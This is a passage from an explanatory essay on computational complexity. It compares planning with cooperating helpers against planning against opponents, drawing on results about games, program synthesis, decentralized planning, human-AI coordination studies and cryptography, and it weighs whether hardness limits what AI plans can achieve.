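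Bosboom and colleagues also study checkers players who want to lose. Deciding whether a player has a move that makes the other side win on its next move is NP-complete, whether the other side tries not to win or cooperates. Finding the first move is hard because one move in checkers can be a long chain of captures. Analysing the replies is easy because a computer can draw the possible captures as a network and quickly check whether the other side can get stuck before it has captured everything. Having to consider every reply makes a problem harder only when the replies are themselves hard to assess or lead to further exchanges.

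### Software that has to work whatever happens

The same contrast between helpful and hostile surroundings arises when a computer writes a program from a specification of what the program should do. Many programs, such as those that control traffic lights, run indefinitely and respond to inputs they do not control. Engineers can specify the required behaviour in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A specification is *satisfiable* if some sequence of inputs and outputs meets it, so a helpful environment could supply the right inputs. It is *realizable* if some program meets it whatever inputs arrive. Such a program is a strategy in the sense used for games.

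*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a two-line specification that is satisfiable but not realizable. The environment can send the signals "request" and "cancel", and the program can send "grant".

- Always: if there is a request, then from the next step onwards there is eventually a grant.
- Always: if there is a cancel or a grant, then there is no grant at the next step.

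A helpful environment could send one request at step 0 and nothing afterwards. The program then meets both lines by sending a grant at step 1 and staying silent after that. A hostile environment could send a request at step 0 and a cancel at every step. The second line then forbids a grant from step 1 on, so the program can't send the grant that the first line requires. No program can meet both lines against this environment, however much computation goes into designing it.

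The specification becomes realizable if the environment promises never to cancel, but a weaker promise is enough: after each request, there will be some later step without a cancel. Chatterjee and colleagues show how much the details of this promise matter. Suppose the step without a cancel may be the step of the request itself, and the program must choose its output at each step before it reads the input. The environment sends a request without a cancel at step 0. If the program sends a grant at step 1, the environment sends a second request at that step, also without a cancel, and cancels at every later step, so the second request never gets a grant. If the program waits at step 1, the environment cancels from that step on, and the first request never gets a grant.

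Computer scientists at first overlooked this difference. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, a lecture on the history of the field, Pnueli (2006) recounts that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each treated a specification as realizable whenever it was satisfiable. This is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In 1988, Roni Rosner argued that a program should meet its specification against every environment, including a hostile one. Pnueli and Rosner published the complexity of that task in 1989, and Pnueli writes that the result discouraged research on the subject for a long time.

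Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s, while realizability is 2-EXPTIME-complete. To decide either, a computer can translate the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the inputs and outputs step by step and accepts the sequences that meet the specification. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the specification, and it may have to guess what will happen later, such as whether another request will come. Guessing does no harm when the environment is helpful, because the environment can make the guess come true. The computer can also explore the automaton piece by piece, without storing all of it. When the environment is hostile, a guess may be wrong, so the computer has to build a second automaton that never guesses. The second automaton can be exponentially larger than the first, and therefore doubly exponential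 in the length of the specification.

*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) also explains why no other method can avoid this growth in the worst case. A fairly short specification can describe an alternating machine with exponential memory. Such machines can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in double exponential time.

The time hierarchy theorem separates PSPACE from 2-EXPTIME without relying on any conjecture. For the hardest specifications, designing a program for a hostile environment therefore provably takes more computation than finding out whether a helpful environment would allow success.

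However, the extra computation can be needed even when the environment is not hostile. Pnueli gives an example of a specification that no program can meet without foreseeing its inputs, even if the environment is indifferent. A planner facing random events would also need all the extra computation if it had to guarantee success for every possible sequence of them. The theorem is about the computation needed to guarantee success whatever happens, and an opponent is one reason to want that guarantee.

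Many useful specifications avoid the doubly exponential running time. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) mentions a restricted form called GR(1), which engineers have used in robotics and which has a polynomial-time method. The running time is polynomial in the number of game states, but that number can be exponential in the number of signals.

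### Planning against one reply or many

Research on automated planning is closest to the example of the factory. In *classical planning*, a state is a list of facts, such as "the firm owns the land" and "the foundations are finished". Each action has preconditions and effects, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. As with helpmate, the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

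The most direct way to add an opponent is to give each action several outcomes and let the opponent choose among them. For example, after the firm applies for a permit, the town could grant it, refuse it or ask for a new survey. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning for every outcome is complete for EXPTIME, which equals alternating polynomial space. If a helper chooses the outcomes, the problem is classical planning again, because the planner can treat each outcome as a separate action.

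In *Stackelberg planning*, the opponent gets only one turn. A leader carries out a whole plan, and a follower then looks for a plan to reach its own goal from the resulting state. The leader tries to make this impossible or as costly as possible. Researchers use the model for computer security, where a firm might choose which weaknesses to fix before an attacker looks for a way in. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) proved that Stackelberg planning is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. The proof resembles the one for helpmate. A computer guesses the leader's actions one at a time, then checks that the follower has no plan. This check is also in PSPACE, because a computer that can decide whether a plan exists can reverse its answer.

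Two problems in the same class may still take very different amounts of computation. For example, translating one PSPACE-complete problem into another could square the size of the instance, which would turn 2¹⁰ steps into 2¹⁰⁰. The only general method for Stackelberg planning as of 2024 searches through the leader's possible plans, of which there can be exponentially many, and solves a classical planning problem for each.

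Classical and Stackelberg planning again fall into different classes if both sides' plans must have polynomial length. Classical planning is then NP-complete, and Stackelberg planning is complete for a class called Σ₂P. *Lecture 35* (Minea, 2019), a set of course notes on alternation, describes a hierarchy of classes between NP and PSPACE according to how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. NP allows only "there is", while Σ₂P allows one switch to "for every", which the follower's single turn requires. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, any efficient translation of Stackelberg planning into classical planning must sometimes make the plans exponentially longer.

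Behnke and Steinmetz also studied simpler kinds of actions. If each action has one effect and its preconditions never require a fact to be false, classical planning is in P, but deciding whether the leader can stop the follower is NP-complete. If actions have no preconditions, both problems are in P. A single reply can turn an easy problem into one with no known fast method or leave it in P, depending on how the actions interact.

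A planner who can finish before anyone responds, and then has to withstand one response, is in a position like the leader's. In that case, the theorems support the claim about harmful plans less than they do when people can respond repeatedly. Even a long series of exchanges adds little computation if the planner can list all the states.

The table compares the helper and opponent versions of each problem. "No" in the last column means that theorists expect a difference but nobody has proved it. The exception is ordinary checkers, where the exact complexity class of the helper version was still open in 2018.

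| Problem | With a helper | With an opponent | Is the gap proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal when all states and moves are listed | NL-complete | P-complete | No |
| Making a logical formula true by taking turns | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | No |
| Chess: checkmating Black, any number of moves | PSPACE-complete (helpmate) | EXPTIME-complete (forced mate) | No |
| Chess: checkmating Black within polynomially many moves | In NP | PSPACE-complete | No |
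| Chess: getting White checkmated by Black | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete (selfmate) | No |
| Checkers in which every move captures | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | No |
| Ordinary checkers | In PSPACE | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Checkers: making the other side win on its next move | NP-complete | NP-complete | Same class |
| Meeting a specification in linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete (satisfiability) | 2-EXPTIME-complete (realizability) | Yes |
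| Planning when someone else chooses each action's outcome | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Planning against a single reply, plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Same class |
| Planning against a single reply, plans of polynomial length | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete | No |

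## The case that cooperation can cost as much

The problems compared so far leave out chance and hidden information, and the other side in them wants either exactly what the planner wants or exactly the opposite. Few cooperative plans are that simple. A firm building a factory with the town's consent still has to deal with storms, foremen who cannot see each other's end of the site, and residents who want the jobs but not the noise. Critics of the view that opposition generally makes planning harder argue that such complications can make planning with cooperation as hard as planning against an opponent, or harder.

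### Storms in place of saboteurs

Papadimitriou (1985), in *Games against nature*, replaced the opponent with chance. In the game with an opponent, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. In his version, a coin toss sets each of the opponent's variables. For example, if the planner sets x, the coin sets y, and the formula is true when they differ, it will be true half the time whichever value the planner chooses. Deciding whether the planner has a strategy that succeeds with a probability of at least ½ is PSPACE-complete, as is the version with an opponent. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes playing against nature as "just as hard" as playing against an evenly matched opponent.

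Papadimitriou found the same for a problem closer to everyday planning. A driver has to cross a network of roads that may fail at any time, with probabilities that depend on where the driver is. Deciding whether some strategy gets the driver across with probability at least ½ is also PSPACE-complete.

When chance affects the outcome, the planner needs a response to everything that may happen, just as it does against an opponent. It also can't drop an option after finding one damaging event, as it could after finding one damaging reply from an opponent. A damaging storm that comes one day in 30 only lowers the option's average result, so the planner has to keep evaluating the option.

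On the other hand, a finished strategy is easier to test against chance than against an opponent. In the ten-turn task with 24.3 million lines of reply, 10,000 lines drawn at random are enough to estimate a strategy's success rate to within about one percentage point. That sample shows little about how the strategy would do against an opponent, who would look for a line that defeats it. But sampling only tests a strategy that has already been found, and Feigenbaum reports that even roughly estimating the planner's best chance of success is PSPACE-hard.

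Harmful plans also face chance events such as the weather, so the claim depends on how much harder an opponent makes a task that already involves chance. In short games, adding an opponent doesn't raise the complexity class. A computer can still check the lines of play one at a time in polynomial memory, averaging over the chance events and taking the opponent's reply that is worst for the planner.

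Defenders of the claim can answer that an opponent does seem to make planning harder when all the states are already listed. In that case, finding the best strategy against chance alone is in P. For games with both chance and an opponent, in which the two sides take turns, the best known result is Anne Condon's from 1992. She showed that deciding whether the planner can win with a probability above ½ is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems for which both a "yes" and a "no" have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof of a "yes" is a list of one action for each state in which the planner moves. Once those actions are fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary planning problem with chance, which a computer can solve in polynomial time to find the planner's lowest probability of winning. The proof of a "no" is a similar list of the opponent's actions.

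| What else affects the outcome | Short game defined by its rules | All states and moves listed |
|---|---|---|
| A helper | NP-complete | NL-complete |
| Chance, with or without a helper | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| An opponent | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Chance and an opponent | PSPACE-complete | In NP ∩ coNP |

According to Garrido-Merchán, nobody knows a polynomial method for the last case in the table, and the problem looks even harder if both sides move at the same time. But nobody has shown that a polynomial method is impossible. This reply therefore depends on a difference in difficulty that would disappear if someone found such a method, and that is in any case much smaller than the difference between PSPACE and EXPTIME.

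### Helpers who see different things

Suppose two foremen work at opposite ends of a building site and cannot talk to each other. Every morning, each foreman sees only whether their own end is wet or dry, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each then sends a convoy of lorries through gate 1 or gate 2. If both ends are wet, the convoys must use different gates, or they will get stuck in the mud. Otherwise, they must use the same gate so that one crew can unload them.

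Each foreman has four possible rules, such as "always gate 1" or "gate 1 if dry, gate 2 if wet", so there are 16 pairs of rules. No pair works on more than three mornings in four, whereas a manager who heard both reports could choose correctly every time. The foremen's choice is also harder than the manager's. A foreman whose end is wet does not know whether the other end is wet or dry, so the best gate depends on what the other foreman would do in each case. The foremen therefore have to compare whole pairs of rules and cannot decide how to respond to each report separately.

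The difference grows quickly if the mud carries over, because the weather on earlier mornings then matters. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains the difficulty by counting the histories that an agent may have observed and the strategies that assign an action to each history. Over three mornings, a foreman can see 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories. With two possible gates after each, a foreman has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies, and the two foremen have about 268 million pairs of strategies.

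The manager can hear 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 different histories and chooses between four combinations of gates after each one. That makes 4⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰, strategies, far more than the foremen have, so the number of strategies doesn't explain why the foremen's problem is harder. The manager can start with the last morning and work backwards, choosing the best of four combinations for each history separately, which means comparing only 336 options. Over ten mornings, the manager would compare about 5.6 million options, while the foremen would have a 1,232-digit number of strategy pairs. No known shortcut avoids searching through such pairs in the worst case.

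Results in complexity theory confirm that planning is much harder when agents have separate information. For a single planner who sees only part of the situation, finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents who share a goal but see different things. The problem is in NEXP because a computer can guess a strategy for each agent and check the result in exponential time, though the strategies themselves may be exponentially long.

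Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem can be as hard as any in NEXP by using a puzzle about tiling a square floor. The puzzle specifies which types of tile may lie next to each other and which type belongs in the corner. A floor about a million squares wide has about a trillion squares, but its width takes only about 20 binary digits to write down, so the puzzle's description is short. Two helpers claim to know a valid way to tile the floor. The environment picks two squares at random and gives each helper the position of only one. Each helper then names a tile for its square.

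- If both have the same square, they must name the same tile.
- If the squares are neighbours, the two tiles must be allowed to lie next to each other.
- If the first helper has the corner square, the tile must be the required type.

The helpers can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of all trillion squares. The test works because the helpers are questioned separately. As Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, a helper who knew both positions could invent two tiles that fit together, even if no valid tiling existed.

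Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no method can solve the hardest instances of planning with helpers who see different things in polynomial time, and Bernstein and colleagues expect these instances to take double exponential time. Planning against an opponent is in P when all the states are listed and everyone can see them, so planning with such helpers is provably harder in the worst case. This is the best evidence against the idea that cooperation is always easier.

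The result depends on what the helpers remember and how their work is connected. If each helper reacts only to what they currently see, the problem is NP-complete for any number of helpers, including one. It is also NP-complete if the helpers share a reward but cannot affect one another's surroundings or observations. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found some classes of cooperative tasks that are solvable in polynomial time.

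### What happens if the helpers can talk

The foremen could reduce this difficulty by sharing their observations over a radio. Garrido-Merchán notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the problem back into one for a single planner. If the pooled observations also reveal the full state, the problem is in P, although the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. Ten helpers with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Opponents have good reason to withhold what they know, so a planner can expect only helpers to share their observations.

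Goldman and Zilberstein qualify this reply. Messages can use up bandwidth, take time or reveal information to competitors. In every class of problem they studied, adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged. For instance, if the drawbacks of sending a message always outweigh the benefits, the helpers are no better off than if they couldn't communicate. Communication makes cooperation easier when its drawbacks are small enough for helpers to share nearly everything that matters.

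Another reply is that opposition still makes the problem harder if what each agent can observe stays the same. *Competition adds complexity*, a 2007 conference paper by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, compares two questions about agents who each see only part of the situation. Let π₁, π₂, … be the agents' strategies.

- With k cooperating agents: ∃π₁ … ∃πₖ such that every agent can expect a positive reward.
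- With two competing teams of k agents: ∃π₁ … ∃πₖ ∀πₖ₊₁ … ∀π₂ₖ such that every agent on the first team can expect a positive reward.

For two or more agents, the cooperative question is NEXP-complete. If each team has at least two members, the competitive question is complete for NEXP^NP, which is NEXP with an oracle that immediately answers any question in NP. An algorithm for the competitive question guesses the first team's strategies and then uses the oracle to check whether the second team has a reply that defeats them.

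The proof extends the tiling puzzle. The first team has to know a valid floor whose last row could not be the first row of any other valid floor. The second team tries to lay another valid floor that starts with that row. If it succeeds, the first team fails even though its own floor is valid.

Nobody has proved that the competitive question is harder. If P equals NP, the oracle adds nothing and the two classes are the same. Goldsmith and Mundhenk also left open the case where a team has only one member, because a lone agent would see all the positions and could cheat in the tiling test. Allen obtained the same class for teams of any size by changing the question so that the first team has to do well only when the second team can also expect a positive reward. This rules out opponents who would sacrifice their own reward to harm the first team.

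Planning can be harder when the people involved have different information, and also when others oppose the plan. A benign plan may involve more of the first difficulty. For example, a relief effort that relies on dozens of scattered volunteers with poor communications could be harder to plan than an attack by one person whom everyone is watching.

### When people want partly the same thing

People who cooperate usually have some interests of their own, but calling the residents helpers assumes that they want exactly what the firm wants. Suppose the firm and the town each propose one of two sites, and the factory goes ahead only if they propose the same one. The first number in each cell is the firm's benefit, and the second is the town's.

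| | Town chooses site A | Town chooses site B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses site A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm chooses site B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has three equilibria. Both sides choose site A in the first and site B in the second. In the third, each side chooses its favourite site with a probability of 60%, and both average only 1.2 because they choose different sites more than half the time. A two-player zero-sum game can also have several equilibria, but they all give the planner the same average payoff.

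A planner can find a minimax strategy for a two-player zero-sum game by linear programming because it needs to consider only its own guaranteed result. Every loss to the planner is an equal gain to the opponent, so knowing the opponent's goals adds no information. When the two sides share some interests, each side's choice also depends on the other's payoffs. If the planner knew which actions each side would sometimes use, it could find their probabilities by solving linear equations. But with 20 actions on each side, there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs of action sets to consider.

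Garrido-Merchán reports that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is complete for the class PPAD. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, for much the same reason that a finite one-way chain with a beginning and no loops must have an end. A computer could find the end by following the chain, but the chain may be exponentially long. Most theorists expect that some problems in PPAD can't be solved in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

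Pure conflict mostly loses its computational advantage when there are more than two sides. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain in total. Finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is therefore PPAD-complete as well. Finding one is easy again if the conflict consists of separate contests between pairs of players and all the gains and losses add up to zero.

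*Succinct games* allow a similar comparison for games too large to write out as a table. A short program computes the two payoffs from a description of the game and the two players' strategies. If each strategy is 100 binary digits long, a player has about 10³⁰ strategies. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, lists different complexity classes for two questions about such games. Deciding whether a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that gives the first player at least a given payoff is EXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether a game with arbitrary payoffs has an equilibrium that gives both players at least that payoff is NEXP-complete.

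These results show that mixed motives can be harder than pure conflict, but they do not show that full cooperation can be. If both sides want the same thing and one planner controls both, the planner only has to find the largest number in the payoff table. In a succinct game, it can guess a pair of strategies and run the program once to check their payoff, so deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is in NP. The best outcome is also an equilibrium, because neither side could gain by changing its strategy.

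| Interests of the two sides in a succinct game | Can the planner get at least a given amount? |
|---|---|
| Identical, with one planner choosing for both | In NP |
| Opposed | EXPTIME-complete |
| Partly shared, and both must get at least that amount in equilibrium | NEXP-complete |

NP and NEXP are known to differ, so the NEXP case is provably harder than the NP case. Pure conflict is in between, and nobody has proved that it differs from either.

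A planner dealing with self-interested people can also avoid much of this difficulty by making an agreement with them. The firm and the town could toss a coin in public and both choose the site it picks, for an average benefit of 2.5 each. Linear programming is enough to find the best arrangement of this kind if the game is written out as a table. The firm could also announce its choice and let the town respond. To find the best announcement, it solves one linear program for each of the town's possible responses. Finding the best announcement becomes NP-hard if the firm is unsure what kind of town it is dealing with. Agreements don't help a planner in a zero-sum game, where any change that helps one side hurts the other.

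### A partner's mistake and an opponent's mistake

The critics' remaining argument is about modelling rather than search. In the example of the two roads, the firm can count on an average of 5 loads a day against a hostile town without predicting anything. With a helpful town, it expects 8 from the north road, but to get them it has to know what the town will do. If the town misunderstands the plan and closes that road for repairs, only 2 loads arrive, the worst possible result.

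*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which a machine moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the machine's choice guarantees it 3 points, and a mistake by the person raises this to 7. In the cooperative game, the machine's choice should give both of them 8 points, but a mistake by the person reduces this to 1. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why programs trained largely against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at games such as Go and Dota without playing people in training.

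One test of cooperation used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. They can move, wait or use an object, but they cannot talk. The test used five kitchens, which cause different problems. In one, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

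The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained programs to imitate them. They kept one imitation for testing and used another as a training partner for a new program. They compared this program with two that had trained without imitations of people, one by playing with itself and the other by playing with a varied population of programs. Those two programs did very well with partners from their own training, but with the imitation kept for testing, they struggled to match even a program that copied human play. The program that had trained with an imitation did much better.

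Planning by explicit search had the same weakness. One planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after its partner moved. Paired with a copy of itself, it did better than the trained programs did with copies of themselves. It did much worse with the imitation human, partly because its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as possible. Giving the planner an exact model of its partner solved much of the problem, but an inexact model could make things worse by getting the two cooks stuck in loops. The researchers could run these planners in only two of the five kitchens because the others required too much computation.

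Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one of the three trained programs, and had them play in all five kitchens. The program that had trained with an imitation human scored higher than the other two programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than in the simulations. In one kitchen, programs that had trained without human data tended to keep walking in one direction, repeatedly colliding with people until the people gave way.

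These results are from 2019, and more recent programs cooperate much better with strangers. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that a program trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits of cooperation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program with many simulated partners in many computer-generated kitchens. The program also learned to predict the game's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does, and it did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners when trained without this task.

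Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with this program and five others in two kitchens it had not seen in training. It achieved the highest average score, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Its training partners were all programs that had learned by playing with copies of themselves, so it did not need recordings of people. This suggests that training with enough variety can replace a detailed model of human behaviour. The program still had to learn to anticipate its partners, however, so the planner seems to need some modelling.

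Cooperation with people also remains harder than cooperation between programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), another set of *Overcooked* experiments, teams of a person and a program generally scored lower than teams of two programs. The researchers attribute this to differences in the participants' experience with the game. Tests with imitation humans can miss such differences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how real and imitation players divided the work, and found that the imitations did not cover the full range of human behaviour. Most experiments involve only one person at a time, although *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one program.

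None of these studies compares how much computation a planner needs to cooperate with people and to beat them. They measure scores, and a low score may result from the wrong training rather than too little of it. A planner with a helper can also fall back on the strategy it would use against an opponent. The firm could choose its road at random and still get 5 loads when the town is friendly, so it needs the extra modelling only to get 8. This fallback is of little use in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, because an uncooperative partner could hold the score to zero.

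Helpers also do some of the modelling themselves. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned the programs' habits during a game. One program always left the pot by the same route, even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to get out of its way. An opponent who noticed the habit would have kept blocking the route.

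## How much worst-case results say about real plans

These complexity classes describe how hard it is to solve the worst instances exactly as problems grow. The firm is planning for one town of fixed size and would accept a plan that will probably work. The theorems about opponents and those about helpers who see different things share this limitation, so doubts about their relevance weaken both sides of the dispute.

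Strictly speaking, a theorem about how running time grows implies nothing about any single case. Aaronson gives an extreme example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. At n = 1,000, an exponential method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps needs barely more than one step, while a polynomial method that takes n^10,000 steps needs a number of steps with 30,001 digits. But methods like these hardly ever come up. According to Aaronson, polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" so often that theorists became comfortable treating the two as the same.

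### Locks made from hard problems

Those who think the theorems matter stress that they cover every method, whoever uses it. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that complexity theory is a better guide to the limits of AI than the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition. Adams uses this argument to oppose nationalising the AI industry or banning research, so the essay's publisher, the investment firm Pebblebed, may have an interest in its conclusion.

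His model is cryptography, which forces an attacker to solve a hard problem. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion billion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that time and adds almost nothing to the work of someone who has the key. A more intelligent attacker would do better only if a much faster method existed, and nobody has found one for the best ciphers. Exotic hardware may not help either. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, surveyed proposals to solve NP-complete problems with soap bubbles, quantum computers, time travel and other physical means, and did not believe any would work efficiently.

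Cryptography rests on unproved assumptions, however. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on almost every instance. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson thinks that such problems almost certainly exist. One candidate is finding approximately the shortest line between any two points of a high-dimensional grid, where typical instances are as hard as the worst ones.

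Cryptographers choose problem instances for their difficulty, whereas nobody chooses a town's objections to a factory that way. Adams concedes that he has no exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety. He suggests that people should deliberately build obstacles for AI systems out of hard problems, something cryptographers have decades of experience doing. He also suggests that AI systems will run into plenty of hard problems anyway, but that depends on how often real tasks produce hard instances, and he offers only textbook examples, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

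A hard problem also stops only opponents who have to solve it. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking ciphers, such as intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and placing back doors in software. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often one of the least important influences on a system's security. Similarly, a commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit what it could do.

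### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Critics often cite the problem of finding the shortest tour. It is NP-hard, yet Gwern reports that people have found the best possible tour of as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they had come within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. Gwern also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult, but DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. Natural proteins are a special set of instances of the problem, since evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

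Aaronson gives several reasons why people cope so well. Practical instances often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easier. People often need only a better solution than their competitors have. They also abandon lines of thought that would lead to a hopeless search, usually without noticing. A planner with several ways to reach its goal can do the same. If building the factory at the edge of one town would mean solving an enormous scheduling problem, the firm can look at another town. But Aaronson adds that people tend to run into the hard instances when they insist on the best possible solution.

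Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the limits of AI, although *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that it has none. One commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, pointed out that sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The commenter thought complexity was a decent guide to practical difficulty, especially the complexity of finding an approximate answer in an average case.

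Average-case performance is harder to rely on when there is an opponent, because the opponent can seek out the worst case. Gwern gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than merge sort but extremely slow on some lists. For a million items, merge sort needs at most about 20 million comparisons, while a simple version of quicksort can need 500 billion. Such lists rarely arise by accident, but an attacker who knows that a website uses quicksort can send one to tie up the server.

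This supports the claim that opposition makes planning harder. Unlike the weather or a helper, an opponent has a reason to look for the situations that a planner handles worst, so the planner cannot assume that the situations it faces will be typical. However, the attacker needs to know the method, and quicksort can be defended with little extra computation. Quicksort repeatedly picks an item and divides the rest into the items that come before it and those that come after. If the program picks the item at random, no list is reliably slow to sort, for the same reason that a town cannot reliably block a firm that chooses its road at random.

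### What approximation changes

Succinct games, which have enormous numbers of strategies, show how much less computation a planner needs when a small error is acceptable. Suppose the firm and the town each choose one of 2¹⁰⁰ strategies at the same time, and a short program computes who wins. The *value* of this game is the firm's chance of winning if both sides use their minimax strategies. Finding it exactly is EXPTIME-complete. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the value to within, say, ten percentage points.

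The exact minimax strategy may mix so many of the 2¹⁰⁰ strategies that nobody could write it down. But a theorem that Fortnow and colleagues use implies that the firm can choose at random from a list of 3,466 strategies and still guarantee a chance of winning within ten percentage points of the best possible. The list's length grows with the logarithm of the number of available strategies, so squaring that number only doubles the length.

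The firm can find such a list by playing the game repeatedly against a simulated town. In the two-roads example, it starts by choosing each road half the time, and the town responds by blocking the north road. Since the south road would have done better, the firm makes it a little more likely in the next round. Once the probability of the north road falls below ¼, the town switches to blocking the south road, and the firm starts making the north road more likely again. The average of the firm's strategies over many rounds approaches the minimax strategy. With 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, about 62,000 rounds are enough to get within ten points, if the simulated town always finds its best response.

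Finding that response is difficult because the firm has to answer NP questions such as "does the town have a strategy that beats at least 60% of these?" Fortnow and colleagues showed that a randomised computer could find nearly optimal strategies in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions. They also showed that estimating the value is complete for the class promise-S₂P. In a problem of this class, each side submits one piece of evidence. If the answer is yes, one side has evidence that nothing from the other can defeat, and if the answer is no, the other side does. The "promise" is that the value is not too close to the threshold. The class is contained in the promise version of Σ₂P, which has a single switch from "there is" to "for every", so theorists expect it to be far easier than EXPTIME.

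The class still includes every problem in NP, so unless P equals NP, no fast method can estimate the value of every such game. An estimate to within ten percentage points also cannot distinguish a 5% chance of success from no chance. If the firm wants an error of at most 10% of the true value, however small that value is, it must make this distinction. Fortnow and colleagues showed that this kind of estimate is at least as hard as any problem in Π₂P, which mirrors Σ₂P but starts with "for every". It is therefore harder than an estimate to within ten points, unless a widely held conjecture is wrong. Approximation reduces the computation less for a planner willing to gamble on a tiny chance of success than for one that wants to know whether its chance is nearer 60% or 80%.

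The result applies to games in which both sides choose once and every strategy has a short description. It does not apply to chess on large boards. With perfect play, White either can or cannot force a win, so the value is 1 or 0, and an estimate within ten percentage points would be enough to determine it exactly. A planner can therefore save computation at chess only by giving up certainty about the result.

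### Chess and Go without a solution

Nobody knows the result of a perfectly played game of chess, and Go is also unsolved on its standard 19 × 19 board. IBM's Deep Blue nevertheless beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Gwern uses these games, which are both computationally hard in the relevant sense, against the technologist Nathan Myhrvold's suggestion that computationally hard problems would keep people in work. In the same passage, Myhrvold listed chess and Go among the things that machines already did better than people.

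Chess programs succeed by searching only a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring how promising each resulting position is. This score is called an *evaluation*. Early programs calculated it using rules written by people, such as counting the pieces. A learned evaluation uses a neural network trained on many earlier games or positions to estimate the chance of winning.

The evaluation replaces the part of the tree that the program does not search. In the ten-turn task with 30 moves at each turn, a guaranteed win requires checking 24.3 million lines. With a perfect evaluation, the planner could evaluate the 30 positions it can reach, pick the best, wait for the reply and repeat, for a total of 150 evaluations over its five moves. Looking further ahead helps when the evaluation is imperfect, but a planner with a better evaluation needs less search to reach the same strength.

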